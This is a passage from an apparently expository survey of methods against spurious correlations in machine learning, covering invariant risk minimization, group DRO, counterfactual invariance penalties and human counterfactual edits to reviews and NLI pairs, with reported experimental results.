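The penalty is weaker than the requirement it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the digits task to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour, and changed the numbers. Shape now predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. When colour became correct only 10% of the time, the ideal version of the method had a test loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28 and the practical version 0.38. (The loss is half the squared error, with labels of 1 and −1.)

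The practical version failed because the penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions together would help. The model it found was too confident when shape and colour agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed. These errors cancelled out in both training environments, so the penalty was zero even though the model relied on colour even more than the ordinarily trained model did. All three models would still choose the same label for every image, so in this example the failure affected their confidence but not their accuracy.

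Even the ideal version of invariant risk minimization needs enough training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some hidden features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently in each environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, the best solution leaves out the environmental ones only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Photographs whose backgrounds vary in 100 independent ways would require at least 101 environments. With fewer, some combination of background features has the same relation to the label in every training environment, as rainfall and the gauge reading did in both years. Using that combination lowers the training error, so the best solution uses it.

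More environments may not help if the data are a non-linear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model for this case that ignores the environmental features on inputs like those in training and uses them on all others. It has almost no penalty and looks nearly perfect in training. But in an environment that is far enough from the training ones and sufficiently reverses the environmental relations, its error rate exceeds 0.975 − q, where q shrinks quickly towards zero with distance, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The proof shows that the objective allows such a model, but not that training would find it. In the coloured-digits experiment, training evidently found a better one. Still, a low penalty on the training environments is no evidence that a model will work in a very different one.

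### Minimising the error of the worst group

If one already suspects a particular spurious feature, there is a more direct approach. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected feature. In one of their data sets, which they made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, then minimises the error of whichever group does worst:

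minimise max_g E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | group g] over θ

where ℓ is the error on one example and θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high error.

The result depends on how the examples are grouped. If the groups were the two training environments of the coloured digits, a model trained with the same objective would still use colour, which predicts the label better than shape does in both. If the digits were instead grouped by label and colour, the reversed test environment would be a mixture of the same four groups in different proportions, so a model that did well in every group would also do well in the test environment.

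Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on the bird pictures, on photographs of celebrities and on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In the celebrity photographs, the label was blond or dark hair and the suspected feature was gender. In MultiNLI, the suspected feature was negation, which is associated with contradiction, as in SNLI. The smallest groups had very few examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures of birds showed waterbirds on land.

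At first the method helped only with the birds. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so even the worst group has hardly any training error left to minimise. The failures appear only on new examples. The researchers therefore stopped training early or penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, so that the networks could no longer fit everything and had to trade one group's errors against another's. After tuning both methods, they obtained these test accuracies:

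| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. A simpler remedy, giving every group equal weight in training, came close to these results on the two image tasks, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training.

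These gains depend on someone having identified the spurious feature and recorded it for every training example. The tuning also used the worst group's accuracy on validation data, so those examples needed group labels too, although the finished model can make predictions without them. Invariant risk minimisation requires only environment labels and is meant to discover the spurious features itself, but there is less assurance that it has removed them.

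### Ordinary training as a competitor

Invariant risk minimisation is one of many methods that learn from several environments, or domains, to do well in a new one. By 2020 researchers had tested these methods with different networks, data sets and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with nine methods and seven image data sets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain. They then repeated the whole study twice, training 45,900 networks in total.

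Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the state of the art on all seven data sets. On four standard ones, its average accuracy in unseen domains was 0.8 to 2.0 points above the best published result they list. Some of that lead is probably because they used larger networks than most earlier work on two of these data sets and also varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. But that also counts against the earlier claims, since these improvements had helped as much as the special methods.

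DomainBed also drew attention to the problem of choosing settings such as λ. Researchers usually pick the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. For the coloured digits, this would favour ordinary training, at 87.4%, over the invariant model, at 70.8%. Choosing by accuracy in the test environment would favour the invariant model, but it requires labelled data from an environment that is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

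The result is less damaging for data in which a spurious relation reverses. In every DomainBed data set except the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Ordinary training can do well on those data sets and still fail badly when a background or colour becomes associated with a different label.

Researchers continue to develop the idea. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies invariant risk minimisation to learning without labels. The 2020 rankings come from image classifiers that are small by 2026 standards, so they may not hold for current models.

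### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues start from an attribute Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to infer a reviewer's rating. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z'

up to cases that have probability zero. This is a condition on every single text, and nobody can check it in ordinary data, which contain each review in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of it that one can check.

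Veitch and colleagues divide the text into a part that Z affects and a part that it does not. A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the unaffected part. The implications for the data depend on whether the text affects the label or the label affects the text. They call the structure causal when the text affects the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. They call it anti-causal when the label affects the text, as when a reviewer's star rating reflects an opinion that shapes what they write.

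| Structure | Why Z and Y are associated | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal | Selection only, and purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

In the anti-causal case, suppose again that 80 of the 100 horror reviews and 20 of the 100 romance reviews are negative. A perfect model would predict "negative" in the same proportions, so its predictions would be associated with genre even if it ignored genre. Forcing it to predict "negative" equally often in both genres would cause at least 60 mistakes in the 200 reviews, limiting its accuracy to at most 70%. Among reviews with the same rating Y, however, a model that ignores genre should predict "negative" equally often for horror and romance, a condition called independence given Y.

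The reverse holds in the causal case with confounding. Suppose detailed reviews get more helpful votes, and book reviews are more cheerful and get more votes whatever they contain. Detail and cheerfulness are unrelated overall. But among reviews with many votes, a cheerful one is more likely to be about a book. That already helps explain its votes, so it is less likely to be detailed. Holding the label fixed creates an association, as in Pearl's example of the two coins. A model that uses only detail would therefore satisfy independence from Z but fail independence given Y.

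### Turning the conditions into penalties

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective that grows as the model departs from the required condition. They measure the departure by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. For an attribute and a label with two values each, the penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )
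conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y) )

The marginal penalty enforces independence from Z, and the conditional penalty enforces independence from Z given Y. Both require a record of Z, or a proxy for it, for each training example, but not several environments or edited texts. The analyst has to know the causal structure to choose between them, because the two conditions are generally incompatible and the wrong penalty can remove useful information without making the model invariant. Researchers have since tried similar penalties on reward models.

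A model can also satisfy the right condition without being invariant. Suppose that, among reviews with the same rating, changing the genre would turn ten of a model's predictions from positive to negative and ten others from negative to positive. The proportions stay the same, so the penalty is zero, but twenty predictions depend on the genre. Similarly, the two models of the severely ill patient had identical death rates but gave opposite answers about the individual. The condition can also hold by accident when some values of Z never occur in training, or when the attribute and the text have a common cause that the graph leaves out.

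### What invariance guarantees in a new domain

An invariant model should be less affected by changes in the spurious association, and Veitch and colleagues prove a version of this. They compare domains that share a causal graph and label proportions but differ only in the confounder's distribution or in how cases enter the data. For anti-causal data, the invariant model with the lowest error in the training domain also has the lowest error of any invariant model in the new domain, because each rating still produces the same unaffected text when the mixture of genres changes.

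For causal data, the theorem also requires the association to be purely spurious and to come from either selection or confounding, but not both. If it comes from confounding, the effects of the confounder and the text on the label must also be additive. Otherwise the text might relate to the label differently in each domain, and no amount of training data from one domain would be enough to determine how.

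The theorem compares invariant models only with each other, so a model that uses the attribute may do better. For example, a phrase that appears only in positive reviews of romances is a reliable sign of a positive review in every domain, but an invariant model has to ignore it because its presence depends on genre. If the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, an invariant model loses no useful information this way, and the best one also has the lowest possible error in the worst domain.

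### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained further for each task. In the first test, the model had to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The researchers created a spurious feature by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes, associated with the rating, to very common words in the reviews. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could produce true counterfactuals by swapping them. With the conditional penalty, which fits this anti-causal task, swapping changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and increasing that penalty further made the model inaccurate.

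Two further tests used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute, with star ratings as a proxy. One model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful (causal), and another predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing" (anti-causal). To see whether sentiment affected the predictions, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the models less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made the clothing model more sensitive.

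They then varied the association between sentiment and label. In training, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones were labelled helpful. As the test data moved towards the opposite pattern, models trained the ordinary way did much worse, and their accuracy fell below chance when 80% of positive reviews were labelled helpful. Models trained with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy, though they started from a somewhat lower level. This is good evidence that the penalty works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers had made sure they held by creating the association themselves, requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful.

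MultiNLI is a less artificial test, because its association between negation and contradiction came from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. They wrote each sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which made its predictions perfectly invariant but useless.

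Training on copies of the reviews with the attribute flipped is a more direct way to reach the same goal, because the model learns invariance for each review and not just on average. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that such copies are often hard to obtain for text.

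## Human edits that flip the label, 2019 to 2021

Kaushik and colleagues, who first posted their paper in September 2019, used copies with the label flipped instead of an attribute. They paid workers to edit film reviews and NLI sentence pairs, and trained models on the originals and the edited copies together. (Other researchers had already swapped gendered words automatically while keeping the label.)

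### How the workers edited the texts

The reviews came from IMDb, a standard data set of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 of the remaining training reviews at random, half of them positive. They showed each review to two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to edit it so that the opposite label was accurate, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. The method depends on the last instruction, because a worker who wrote a new review from scratch would bring in whatever usually goes with praise, including the genres that people tend to praise.

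Over four weeks the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They accepted neither edited version for 60 originals and kept one for each of the other 2,440, choosing at random if they had accepted two. They used 1,707 of these pairs for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints a very short pair of reviews. The original reads "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The edited version reads "Long, fascinating, soulful. Never have I been so sad to see ending credits roll." The worker replaced three words but kept "Long", although it was probably a complaint, so a model trained on both versions is given that word once with each label.

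Most reviews are longer and offer more ways to reverse the verdict. Some workers inserted phrases, such as "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes". Others suggested sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Two workers with the same review often changed different parts of it. To measure this, Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The result was 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews. The edited words are therefore one worker's selection from the words that express the review's sentiment.

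For NLI, the researchers drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI. In one task, annotators rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two other labels and left the premise alone. In a second task, annotators rewrote the premise in the same way and left the hypothesis alone. Each original therefore has four edited versions. The table shows three edits of two originals.

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
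|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
| New hypothesis | As above | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| New hypothesis | As above | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |
| None (original) | A woman is cutting something with scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Entailment |
| New premise | A woman is reading something about scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Contradiction |

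(A strict reader might call the last pair neutral, since someone reading about scissors could also be using a tool.) Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers decided cases where the three disagreed. They kept an original only if it had valid edits of both kinds for both labels, and discarded about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 originals with 6,664 edited versions for training, and 400 originals with 1,600 edited versions for testing.

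Workers had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 earlier tasks, with more than 97% approved. 713 people took part, and the final data includes edits by 518 of them. The researchers paid 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check, for a total of $10,778.14. Editing a review took about five minutes in pilot studies, so the pay came to roughly $7.80 an hour, slightly above the federal minimum wage.

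### Accuracy on originals and edited copies

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, adds up a weight for each word, and naive Bayes combines word frequencies in a similar way. Neither uses word order. The Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, learned only from these reviews. ELMo and BERT had already learned from large amounts of other text.

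Each cell of the table shows the accuracy on the 488 original test reviews, followed by the accuracy on their edited copies.

| | 1,707 originals | About 3,400 originals | 1,707 originals and their edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 83.7 / 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 86.1 / 91.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 85.0 / 92.0 |
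| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 90.2 / 86.1 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The SVM's accuracy fell from 80.0% on the originals to 51.0% on the edited copies, about the level of guessing, while BERT's fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT held up better because it had seen much text in which the spurious patterns of film reviews do not hold. Training on more of the original reviews helped the simpler models little. Even with 19,000 of them, the SVM reached only 60.9% on the edited copies.

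The middle column shows the equal-size baseline, a model trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set contains. Compared with this baseline, training on the augmented data raised BERT's accuracy by 9.0 points on edited reviews and lowered it by 1.7 points on originals. With only 488 test reviews, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The gains on edited reviews are less impressive than they look, because the same pool of workers produced the edits for training and testing. Workers who made a review positive often added "great", "best" or "amazing", and a model can learn this habit. An SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on edited test reviews but only 58.3% on originals. By comparison, an SVM trained on the same number of originals scored 80.0% on originals. BERT could also tell an edited review from an original 77.3% of the time, so a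 model could in principle learn separate rules for each.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits only for testing, partly because a model trained on them might pick up new shortcuts. Researchers who knew the tasks well edited test examples from ten data sets, usually so that the label changed, without looking at any model's answers. On 488 film reviews, a BERT model scored 93.8% before the edits and 84.2% after them, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. Researchers who had not written the edits were tested on at least 100 of the reviews and scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after them. The edits hardly made the reviews more difficult for people, so BERT's lower score reflects something it had failed to learn.

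### How "horror" loses its weight

Kaushik and colleagues examined the weights of an SVM trained on the originals and found "horror" among the strongest predictors of a negative review and "romantic" among the strongest predictors of a positive one. Neither word was a strong predictor in an SVM trained on the combined set.

Suppose that "horror" and "boring" each appear in 40 negative and 10 positive originals. The workers leave "horror" in place, so, like genre in the earlier example, it ends up in equally many reviews of each kind and gets little weight. But they delete "boring" from the 40 negative reviews to make them positive. If the 10 positive reviews said "never boring", the workers could make them negative by deleting "never". Counting originals and edited versions together, "boring" would then appear in 50 negative and 10 positive reviews, raising the ratio from 4:1 to 5:1.

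Many other words that seem irrelevant also lost their weight, including "my", "has", "script" and "your". Kaushik and colleagues say that workers never edited such words because they have no bearing on sentiment, but their list includes "even", which is also among the words workers most often removed and inserted. The cancellation is exact only for words that no worker edits.

The researchers also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on the rest, which by design is compatible with either label. The SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still reached 58% to 60% accuracy on ordinary test reviews, so the unedited text contained some information about the label, though ELMo and BERT did no better than guessing.

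### Reviews of other things

If the models had been relying on features specific to film reviews, augmentation should help most on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews from six product categories (including appliances and gift cards), Twitter posts and Yelp reviews of businesses. Here the first number is for training on about 3,400 original reviews, and the second is for training on the augmented set of the same size.

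| | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Models trained on augmented data did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except ELMo on Amazon reviews. BERT gained 5.1, 3.6 and 4.1 points. These results are stronger evidence than those on edited reviews, because no Mechanical Turk worker had edited the test texts.

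But these test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a model could have gained accuracy just by predicting the more common label more often. The three researchers and a new co-author, Amrith Setlur, later balanced the test sets and repeated the comparison with four models. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained on the augmented data were more accurate in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. Compared with the earlier tests, the gain for naive Bayes on Amazon reviews shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3, while the gain for BERT on Twitter grew from 3.6 to 10.2. The direction of the effect on sentiment classification thus looks much more reliable than its size.

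A baseline of equal size takes less work to produce, because a worker could label more than one ordinary example in the five minutes an edit takes. The comparisons outside film reviews used only sets of about 3,400 examples, so they don't show whether a much larger number of ordinary reviews would have worked as well.

The benefit also does not extend to every model and domain. Bae and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a larger successor of BERT, on the same 1,707 originals. It scored 94.1% on original test reviews and 92.3% on edited ones, so most of the gap between the two had closed without any augmentation. Adding the human edits raised its accuracy on short excerpts from film reviews (79.4% to 88.7%) and on Twitter posts (73.0% to 80.7%). But accuracy fell on Yelp (94.9% to 92.2%) and on food reviews (95.2% to 94.3%), even though the edits doubled the training set. These figures are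 averages of three runs.

### Sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT for NLI on several mixtures of data and tested it separately on original pairs, pairs with a new premise, and pairs with a new hypothesis.

| Training data | Original pairs | New premise | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| About 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
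| About 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,666 originals and their 6,664 edited versions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

BERT did well on edited film reviews, but in natural language inference its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the premise was edited. With 8,300 training pairs, augmentation raised accuracy by 20.0 points on pairs with an edited premise and by 3.5 points on pairs with an edited hypothesis, but lowered it by 4.3 points on original pairs. The model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs was more accurate than the augmented one on edited hypotheses, but 10 points less accurate on edited premises.

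A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses of 500,000 ordinary pairs was right on 69.0% of original pairs but on only 15.4% of those with a new premise. The two new-premise versions of a pair keep its hypothesis and have the other two labels. The model predicts the same label for all three, so it gets both new versions wrong when it is right on the original, and one of them right when it is wrong on the original. Its expected accuracy on the new versions is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%, close to the measured figure.

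In the augmented training set, each original hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the label. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 44.0% on original pairs after training on this set, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Most of the remaining advantage over guessing came from the original pairs in the training set. A hypothesis-only model trained only on the edited versions scored 32.4%, slightly less than always choosing the most common label.

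The edits thus removed a known shortcut from the training data. But the design of the data set guarantees its removal for unedited hypotheses, and models score better on the new-premise test if they avoid that same shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on NLI data from another source, and later comparisons with ordinary data were less favourable. Researchers still use the edited pairs as an out-of-distribution test, including in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which extends them to other languages.

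### A cause measured with noise

The 2019 experiments did not explain why a model would use a spurious feature when the text also contains the real one. In their second paper, Kaushik and colleagues propose an explanation based on measurement error and work it out for a model with two numerical features.

Let x₁ be how favourable the wording of a review is and x₂ how romantic the film is. A hidden common cause z, such as the production quality of romances compared with other films, makes the two go together. Only x₁ affects the label y, which is also treated as a number here:

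x₁ = z + u₁
x₂ = z + u₂
y = x₁ + u_y

To keep the arithmetic simple, every coefficient is 1, and z and the u terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear regression predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and the weights with the smallest average squared error satisfy

Var(x₁) · β₁ + Cov(x₁, x₂) · β₂ = Cov(x₁, y)
Cov(x₁, x₂) · β₁ + Var(x₂) · β₂ = Cov(x₂, y)

Both features have a variance of 2. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1, since they share only z. The covariance with y is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. So

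2β₁ + β₂ = 2
β₁ + 2β₂ = 1

The solution is β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. The spurious feature x₂ predicts the label but gets no weight because x₁ already contains everything x₂ could contribute.

Now suppose that the model sees x₁ only with some random error of variance s. The error is unrelated to everything else, so it leaves the covariances alone and raises the variance of the measured x₁ to 2 + s:

(2 + s)β₁ + β₂ = 2
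β₁ + 2β₂ = 1

From the second equation, β₁ = 1 − 2β₂. Substituting this into the first gives

β₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)
β₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

With s = 1, the weight is 0.6 on the real cause and 0.2 on the spurious feature. At s = 3, both weights are one third. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on the real cause goes to 0 and the weight on the spurious feature goes to 0.5. This happens because x₂ is evidence about z, and z is evidence about the true value of x₁, which is useful when x₁ is measured unreliably. The misrecorded severities in the hospital had a similar effect.

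Using x₂ is the right choice as long as nothing changes. With s = 1, the average squared error is 1.60 for the two-feature model and 1.67 for the best model that uses only the measured x₁. But if x₂ depended on z in the opposite direction in another setting, the two-feature model's error would rise to 1.92, while the other model's would stay at 1.67.

A computer reads the words of a review without error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples represents the meaning of the text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to noise. If so, BERT's advantage over the Bi-LSTM may come partly from measuring x₁ more accurately.

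### Two readings of an edit

In this model, an editor who rewrites a review to fit the other label intervenes on x₁. Each review then appears with two values of x₁, one for each label, and z no longer determines x₁. The covariances of x₂ with x₁ and with the label both become zero, so the second equation reduces to 2β₂ = 0 at any noise level. If x₁ keeps a variance of 2, its weight at s = 1 is 0.67. Noise still reduces the real feature's weight, but it no longer shifts weight to the spurious feature.

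This causal reading fits an annotator who reads a review and decides whether it is positive. Kaushik and colleagues also give an anti-causal reading, in which the experimenter intervenes on the label, here the reviewer's opinion. The editor then simulates the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged.

The two readings lead to different predictions about ordinary data. In the anti-causal model, the wording is an imperfect sign of the opinion, so the spurious feature gets some weight even without measurement error. With all coefficients and variances set to 1 again, the weights are 0.625 for the wording and 0.125 for the spurious feature. For the edited data, both readings lead to the same prediction. Intervening on the label also breaks its link with the common cause, so the weight on the spurious feature falls to zero.

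Under either reading, the result holds only if the editors leave x₂ alone and their own habits do not introduce new associations.

### Replacing words with noise

The regression also suggested an experiment. If the words that editors change correspond to x₁, adding noise to them should make a model rely more on spurious features and hurt it most in new domains. Noise in the other words should have the opposite effect. In the example with s = 1, also adding noise of variance 1 to x₂ changes the weights from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.625 and 0.125.

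Kaushik and colleagues replaced a growing share of either the edited or the unedited words in the 1,707 original training reviews with random words from the vocabulary. They repeated this five times for each setting and tested the resulting models on clean text. The table gives the accuracies without noise, with all edited words replaced, and with all unedited words replaced, where guessing would score 50%.

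| | No noise | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| SVM, Twitter | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| BERT, Twitter | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

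The SVM fits the prediction well. Without the edited words it still scored 76.7% on film reviews, so it had found other signs of the label, but these were worthless on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. On the edited film reviews, where the same signs now went with the opposite label, it scored 17.1%. Replacing the unedited words instead made it worse on film reviews and better everywhere else. (The paper elsewhere gives 80.0% for what appears to be the same SVM on the same film reviews without noise, so the loss on film reviews may be much smaller than the table suggests. This does not affect the other domains.)

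BERT's results fit this pattern less well. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised its accuracy on Yelp from 83.7% to 85.4% and on Amazon from 76.2% to 78.6%, but replacing all of them lowered its accuracy on every dataset. Most words in a review are unedited, so replacing them all turned most of the text into nonsense, which probably hurts a model that uses context more than one that only counts words. Even so, BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell much less than it did when the edited words were replaced.

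Many theories would predict that replacing "boring" and "great" with random words does harm. The contrast between film reviews and other domains is more informative, as is a comparison with words chosen automatically. The researchers repeated the test with the words that had the highest attention weights in a neural network, and with those that had the largest calculated influence on its output. For the SVM, noise in the high-attention words lowered accuracy on Yelp only from 79.9% to 75.9%, and noise in all the other words lowered it to 74.4%. The human editors had evidently identified something that these two methods missed.

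Highlighting may be a cheaper way to get the same information. In an older set of reviews, people had marked the passages that showed the sentiment. Replacing these passages lowered the score of Longformer, a model for long texts, by 26.4 points on Yelp, while replacing everything else lowered it by 3.9. The SVM's two drops were much closer, at 16.9 and 14.6 points. The researchers also note that it is less clear how to train a neural network on highlights than on edited reviews, which can simply be added as training examples.

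The NLI experiment used pairs in which people had marked at least ten words as the reason for the label. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI, which it had not trained on, fell from about 77% to 53% when noise replaced the marked words, and to about 72% when noise replaced the unmarked words. Noise in the unmarked words did limited harm but did not improve accuracy. The comparison is uneven because many pairs had far more marked than unmarked words, so noise in the marked words replaced more of the text.

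Kaushik and colleagues point out that a spurious feature can still be predictive in a new domain. An association between genre and sentiment in book reviews would not help with reviews of kitchen appliances, but it might well hold for audiobooks, in which case a model that ignored it would lose accuracy without any benefit.

### Human edits compared with style transfer

By 2020 there were style transfer programs, designed to change one property of a sentence, such as its sentiment, and keep the rest. If these could replace the workers, augmentation would cost very little. Kaushik and colleagues tried four of them. With each program, they rewrote the reviews one sentence at a time, joined the results and added the new reviews to the originals. This made a training set as large as the one with human edits.

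| Training data (about 3,400 reviews) | BERT on Amazon | BERT on Twitter | BERT on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Originals and style transfer, range of four programs | 61.8–78.4% | 62.7–79.3% | 77.1–84.7% |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Human edits beat all four programs with every model on every test set. The paper says that style transfer often did better than adding the same number of original reviews, but its figures show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons, 6 of them on Twitter. The original reviews did better in the other 40.

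One likely reason is that the programs often failed to change the sentiment. A BERT model trained only on one program's output scored 37.9% on original reviews, well below chance, as one would expect if many rewritten reviews had kept their old sentiment under the new label. The programs also cut off sentences that exceeded a length limit. The comparison therefore shows that the quality of the edits matters, but leaves open whether programs could make good ones.

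The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is speculative. They write that the distance between messy text and their simple linear model "leaves a gap to be closed", and they offer the model as a useful abstraction and a source of hypotheses, not as a full account of why the edits help. Part of the gap is that the regression has a single causal feature, which the editor changes completely, while a review expresses its sentiment in many places. A worker told to avoid unnecessary changes may stop editing once the label has flipped.

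## Tests against equal amounts of ordinary data, 2020 to 2022

Kaushik and colleagues had shown that human edits to film reviews can make sentiment classifiers more accurate on new kinds of text. But every edit costs money that could have bought an ordinary example, and film reviews might be an unusually favourable case. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups compared edited examples with ordinary ones, matching the two sets by number or by cost, mostly on other tasks. The edited examples often helped no more than the ordinary ones, and sometimes helped less.

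### What an edit is worth

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, included the price of an edit in their experiment. They used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. Workers edited about 4,000 of these questions to reverse the answer, adding or removing at most four words. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) could become "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). The researchers asked for further versions until a model trained on BoolQ was no longer confident of the right answer. Other workers then answered every question, and the researchers dropped those without a clear majority answer. This left 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, each containing an original and its edited versions.

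Let r be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. A group of c questions contains one new question and c − 1 edits, so a budget that would pay for b new questions pays for this many groups:

C = b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

If an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1), a budget for 1,500 new questions pays for 375 groups of four, which is also 1,500 questions. With the same group size, the budget pays for about 2,140 questions at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

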